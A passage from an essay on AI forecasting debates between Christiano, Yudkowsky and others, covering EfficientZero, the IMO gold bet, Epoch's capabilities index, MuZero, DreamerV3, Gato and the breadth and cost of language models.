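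The change was modest. MuZero trains its model of the game only on rewards, values and choices of action, which give the model little feedback. EfficientZero also trains its model by comparing the internal state the model predicts with the state the program computes from the next actual observation. Each state consists of at least a few hundred numbers, so every step of play provides much more feedback. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher in the conversation, called the change a "super obvious thing to do" and wondered why DeepMind had not done it already.

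The size of the gain depends on the comparison. EfficientZero's mean score was 2.7 times the previous best, and its median score was 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky rejected these figures as a measure of progress and wanted to know how much more play the older programs would need to catch up. The writer Gwern guessed about four times as much for the version of MuZero that reuses past experience. Christiano suspected the true factor was higher, but he questioned using MuZero as the baseline. DeepMind had not tuned MuZero for learning from so little play, and MuZero did not hold the record for it even when it came out. By late 2020 the record belonged to SPR, a program from a much smaller academic group. SPR already used the richer kind of prediction but not MuZero's search, and Christiano thought simply combining the two would have beaten the record comfortably.

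He also compared the gain with earlier ones. By his rough figures, learning had become four times as efficient in one year, twice as efficient in the next, and four times as efficient in the year of EfficientZero. Given that history, a fourfold gain was ordinary, though it would be large in most fields. He counted 8 of 27 games on which the result was both a significant improvement and faster than trend, but said this small share did not make the gain unimpressive.

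Christiano has the stronger argument here, because Yudkowsky compared EfficientZero with a program built for another purpose, which doesn't establish a trend that EfficientZero could have broken. Yudkowsky's more useful contribution was to ask whether Christiano's view depended on the path to AGI running through crowded, well-funded research. Christiano agreed that it did, and said that anything close to transforming the world would have more work behind it than the language models of 2021. He also said he would be troubled if, for example, the Atari paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

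### The Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a forecast they could check, and the closest they came was a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold within its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. They staked only their reputations. A gold would double the weight given to Yudkowsky's views relative to Christiano's, while no gold would raise Christiano's relative weight by about a tenth.

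In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. On the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano addressed some confusion about the deadline, explaining that Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas his own 8% was for a system built before the contest. The 2025 results satisfied both versions, and the market resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

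Yudkowsky won, although he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano's lower forecast held up because both systems failed on the sixth problem in 2025, which was the hardest under his definition.

It is less clear what the result shows about trends, and Christiano's own post gives reasons on both sides. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that the pace of progress depends more on engineering effort than on gradual scaling. He also wrote that the forecast offered little evidence about extrapolating trends, since theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. The second point was right in 2022, when an outsider could not have drawn a trend line.

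At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's entry scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold, and took up to three days on some problems. In 2025, two systems each scored 35 within the time limit, enough for gold. The systems and conditions differed, but anyone following the contest could see in 2024 that gold was close.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single contest is a narrow measure of progress, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the index and to three other measures, and tested how well each curve predicted later results that were not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description was two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and a steeper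 one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024.

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated slopes of 6 points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for the newer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the change in April 2024, with about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The date and size of the break therefore depend somewhat on the method, but it is fairly certain that a break occurred.

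By the method Christiano used for Go, the break amounts to about three years of progress at the old rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model of June 2026, scored 162.5, which the older trend would not have reached until 2029. Less than five points of this lead came from a sudden jump when reasoning models arrived, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. The rest built up in public over nearly two years of faster progress. Every record-setting model in that period came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so the break happened in the crowded, expensive part of the field, where Christiano expected progress to be smoothest. It was smaller than the break in Go and came with more warning, but Christiano cannot explain it by saying the field was neglected.

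The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch's three accelerating measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and laboratories can train models by trial and error, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. The fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Progress is uneven even within mathematics and programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind a rival's 167.

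GPT-6 Astra's overall score fits the steeper line. Epoch's September data did not yet include the model, but Lee puts it at 166 on the full index. The line predicts about 165 for the start of September 2026 and 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from roughly three points below to six above, so 166 is within the interval throughout that period. Scores from different dates are not exactly comparable, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the one model that can be checked, differs by only one point, with 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's analysis.

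The leading models score highly but do not yet match employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. Yudkowsky made a similar point about GPT-3 in 2021, comparing it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is economically almost worthless. If the last few per cent matter that much, the index can rise steadily before an abrupt change in what the models are useful for. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 earns it a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Epoch's trend line shows how fast scores are rising, but not at which score such a change would come.

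## What later systems showed about generality

Later systems extended AlphaZero's method to new kinds of task, but they were somewhat more complicated or weaker, and each trained network still did one job. If capability across many domains took little design, the method should have kept spreading without growing much more complicated. The systems with by far the widest range came from a different line of research and learned from human writing.

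### The descendants of AlphaZero

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to determine which position follows a move, and MuZero learns a substitute for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad \mathbf p^k,v^k=f(s^k)$$

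The function $h$ turns past observations, such as Atari screens, into a hidden state, an array of numbers. Given a hidden state and a possible action, $g$ predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Then $f$ returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did. The tree search runs entirely on hidden states, which don't have to resemble a real board as long as they lead to good predictions.

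MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games. It still received some information about the rules, namely the legal moves in the actual position and the result of each game. It used one method for all 60 games, with some different settings for board games and Atari, but trained a separate network for each game.

MuZero's Atari scores were uneven. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where human testers averaged about 4,800 and 6,500 points. Both games give points rarely, so a program that learns from its score has little to learn from. Extra search also helped much less than in Go. Scores levelled off at around 100 simulations a move, and MuZero played well with just one. On Atari, this limits the benefit of letting an operator increase the search depth, which was why Yudkowsky had valued MuZero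 in 2021.

MuZero does not handle hidden information either, so Mowshowitz's doubt about poker was well founded. A player who always makes the best reply to an opponent's last move becomes predictable, as anyone who has played rock-paper-scissors knows. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, therefore replaced AlphaZero's search with one built on regret. The regret $R(a)$ is how much more a player would have earned so far by always choosing action $a$, and the player next chooses each action with probability

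$$\pi(a)=\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)}$$

Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability and the opponent plays rock. The mixture earns 0 on average, while paper would have earned 1 and scissors −1. Only paper would have done better than the mixture, so only paper has positive regret, and the player switches to it. If the opponent then switches to scissors, regret for rock builds up. When both sides learn this way, each side's average strategy approaches playing each move a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. In poker, the value of an action also depends on the hidden cards, so the network's input includes the probability of each hand a player might hold.

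Student of Games plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a mostly invisible fugitive. It beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best Scotland Yard program, but it won only 2 of 400 Go games against AlphaZero, a gap of about 920 Elo. Schmid and colleagues suspect that its search is less efficient when nothing is hidden, and call this "the price of SoG's generality". They also added a simplification for poker that cuts some 20,000 possible actions to four or five. Student of Games therefore has a wider range than AlphaZero, but its method is more complicated and it is weaker at the games AlphaZero already played. If later systems had become ever broader while staying equally simple, that would have counted heavily against Hanson.

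DreamerV3 is better evidence for Yudkowsky. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) applied it to more than 150 tasks, including robot control, Atari and Minecraft, with the same settings for all of them. The program learns a model of what follows each action, then practises on 16-step sequences that the model predicts, and it does no tree search.

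Experts normally have to retune such programs for each new domain, partly because rewards differ so much in size. Dreamer compresses them with the function

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

Dreamer rescales rewards so that 1 becomes 0.69 and 10,000 becomes 9.2, which shrinks a ten-thousandfold difference to about thirteenfold. When Hafner and colleagues removed techniques of this kind one at a time, each removal hurt performance on some tasks and left others unaffected. Dreamer therefore took plenty of design work, but engineers had to do it only once. For somebody worried about how quickly AI can spread to new domains, that initial work matters less than the work each further domain requires.

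Without human examples, every Dreamer agent learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, which requires obtaining a sequence of 12 items. Training took nine days on one graphics processor (GPU), while an earlier program that began with recordings of human play used 720 GPUs for nine days. The one simplification was that Dreamer did not have to hold down a key to break a block. It needed up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time, while expert players find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025).

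*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the 2025 version in *Nature*, describes Dreamer as outperforming specialised methods. It does overall, but it only matched the best specialist on one set of games, and the paper's comparison on two hours of Atari play leaves out EfficientZero. Each task also had its own network, and Hafner and colleagues left a single model for all domains to future work.

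### One network for hundreds of tasks

DeepMind had already tried one network for everything. The Gato of Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, has 1.2 billion parameters and uses the same ones to play Atari, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It converts words, pictures, joint movements and button presses into tokens, which are numbered symbols, and treats them all as one sequence $s_1,\dots,s_L$. Training raises the probability it gives to each word or action in the data, given everything before it:

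$$\log p(s_1,\dots,s_L)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(s_l\mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})$$

Gato learns by imitation. Reed and colleagues recorded its examples of play from specialist programs as those programs trained, so the compute needed for Gato's breadth includes the compute used to train the specialists.

Gato scored above the midpoint between random play and the specialist's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It reached the human average on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size and design trained only on Atari reached it on 44. At this size, then, training on a wider range of tasks weakened performance somewhat. Gato's conversation was often superficial or wrong.

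Reed and colleagues also tested whether learning some tasks helped with others. They kept four tasks out of the training data, then trained a smaller Gato on a few demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the data gave the best results for swinging up and balancing a pole, while earlier training on text and images alone made results worse on an assembly task. On an Atari boxing game, a network with no earlier training did best. Although one set of parameters could hold hundreds of skills, most of them did little to help with others, and the clearest benefit came between similar tasks. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and after 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network that started from scratch.

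| System | Range | Trained networks | Source of experience | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 3 board games, 57 Atari games | one per game | own play | 1,016 TPUs per board game; 40 TPUs for 12 hours per Atari game |
| Student of Games | 4 games | one per game | own play | similar to an AlphaZero rerun with 3,500 TPUs for self-play |
| DreamerV3 | over 150 tasks | one per task | own play | 1 GPU per agent |
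| Gato | 604 control tasks, plus text and images | one for all | specialists' play, human text and images | 256 TPUs for 4 days, plus the specialists' training |

### Breadth from human text

Gato took its design and training objective from language models, which went much further with them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a standard transformer, to predict the next token of human text, and it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each. In a 2020 comment on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He said that a simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing had beaten more specialised algorithms, then improved substantially just by getting bigger. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else.

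This is stronger support for the claim about simple design than anything in AlphaZero's line, because one trained network covered the whole range. But the 2017 argument about human knowledge does not apply to language models. AlphaGo Zero improved when DeepMind stopped training on human games, whereas a language model without human writing would have nothing to learn from. Another commenter anticipated this in 2017, writing that most of what people know comes from other people and that any general AI would also have to learn from human testimony. Go was different because the board and the moves contain everything there is to know.

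Later models add reinforcement learning, the kind of trial and error AlphaZero used, but they start from a network already trained on a vast amount of human work. A network with random parameters would almost never produce a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reinforce, as with MuZero in Montezuma's Revenge.

Hanson was therefore right that accumulated knowledge matters, but the need for it has done little to prevent rapid gains. In 2017 Yudkowsky said his opponents would have to assume that AI could not quickly absorb what humans already know. Language models absorb much of it in a single training run, so his conclusion still holds on this point, even though he reached it from the opposite observation.

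### "Stack More Layers"

In a published conversation with Ngo on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that this approach would be enough to reach AGI. He suspected that "Stack More Layers alone is not going to take us to GPT-6", meaning a GPT-6 that was a true AGI, because GPT-3's training had not exercised sufficiently deep patterns of problem-solving. In a later published conversation, he conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. He still didn't believe that a GPT with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would perform like a human.

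Taken literally, the forecast has been correct so far. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. As well as scaling up their models, the laboratories added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis fairly well. He had also predicted that better architectures would probably replace those that struggle to use more computing before general intelligence arrived. Reasoning models can work longer on a harder question, which GPT-3 could not do.

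He was less right about how much was missing, though he would not publish his own list of what was. As far as the laboratories have disclosed, they mostly added further training for the same general kind of network, and this made their systems much more capable. Ngo's public list, in his write-up of September 2021, was closer to what happened. Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI: prediction of text and other data, reward for bounded tasks, and reward for long-term goals in rich environments. The first two roughly describe how laboratories made the models of 2026.

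### How uneven the breadth is

Current models have gone furthest beyond human work in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove this in August, but raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

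The Riemann proof does not favor Ngo's view over Yudkowsky's, because Ngo had expected superhuman theorem-proving well before general AI and Yudkowsky had accepted that such a proof could come first. In their discussion, Yudkowsky imagined a shallow system that learned a huge number of proof patterns through self-play and then searched deeply enough to prove the ABC conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers, though he was not sure this would work.

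Another of Yudkowsky's remarks has held up less well. When Ngo imagined a future GPT holding its own against a professor of economics, Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or ones it had read on the internet. He thought repeating old points had almost nothing to do with the ability to do science. He also suspected that systems without general intelligence would remain worse at science than a village idiot. The mathematical results of 2026 are new. To keep his view, one would have to treat mathematics as an exception or grant that these models have a good deal of general intelligence.

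General language models have patchier abilities elsewhere. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests, held a chess tournament for eight of them. OpenAI's o3 won, but its first opponent, Kimi K2, forfeited all four games because it could not produce legal moves. Newer models may play far better. But the models in the tournament could already write working programs, whereas AlphaZero can only play games.

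Results in controlling a body are similarly mixed. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. That success rate is remarkable for a general language model but too low to be useful on a factory floor.

### What the breadth costs

Systems with broad abilities have been expensive to train and have needed far more computation than Dreamer, which used a single GPU. OpenAI used about $3\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about $5\times10^{26}$, some 1,600 times as many, and cost around half a billion dollars.

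Using a given level of ability, by contrast, gets cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a million dollars today would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. Some scores get cheaper even faster. The cost of answering a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen at most 47-fold in that time.

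So far, general capability has been expensive for the first laboratory to reach, as the training bill shows, but falling prices have soon made it cheap for everyone else. This makes it hard for a small group to get there first, and for a leader to remain the only one with the capability.

### Simple methods and smooth progress

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope accepted most of the claim about simple design but rejected the conclusion about speed. He thinks powerful thinking comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data. Researchers designed the transformer for language, and with almost no modification it also learned to recognise images, process audio and play games. He still thought progress towards general AI looked fast but smooth.

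Pope argued that performance on a single task often improves suddenly, while competence across many tasks improves more evenly. He supposed that DeepMind could train a network to sort lists at a superhuman level in about a second, using a general design and no human examples. Nobody would conclude from this that general AI will arrive suddenly, and he thought nobody should conclude it from Go either. The comparison slightly understates the achievement in Go, which people had found hard for centuries, but it shows why learning one narrow task quickly is weak evidence of sudden progress towards general AI.

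Averaging across tasks smooths progress only if the jumps come at different times. Suppose an index covers 100 tasks, and each task's score jumps from 0 to 100. The index rises one point at a time if the jumps are spread out, but 30 points at once if a change to the shared method triggers 30 of them together. Simultaneous jumps become more likely as more tasks depend on one simple method, so generality of method weakens Pope's argument somewhat. Reasoning models were a change of this kind, but most of the gain that followed on Epoch AI's index came gradually. That is closer to what Pope describes than to a sudden takeoff, although it is only one case.

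Pope also pointed out that DeepMind cannot generate a million examples of scientific advances on demand, as it could with games of Go. This is now nearly possible in formal mathematics, but not in most sciences.
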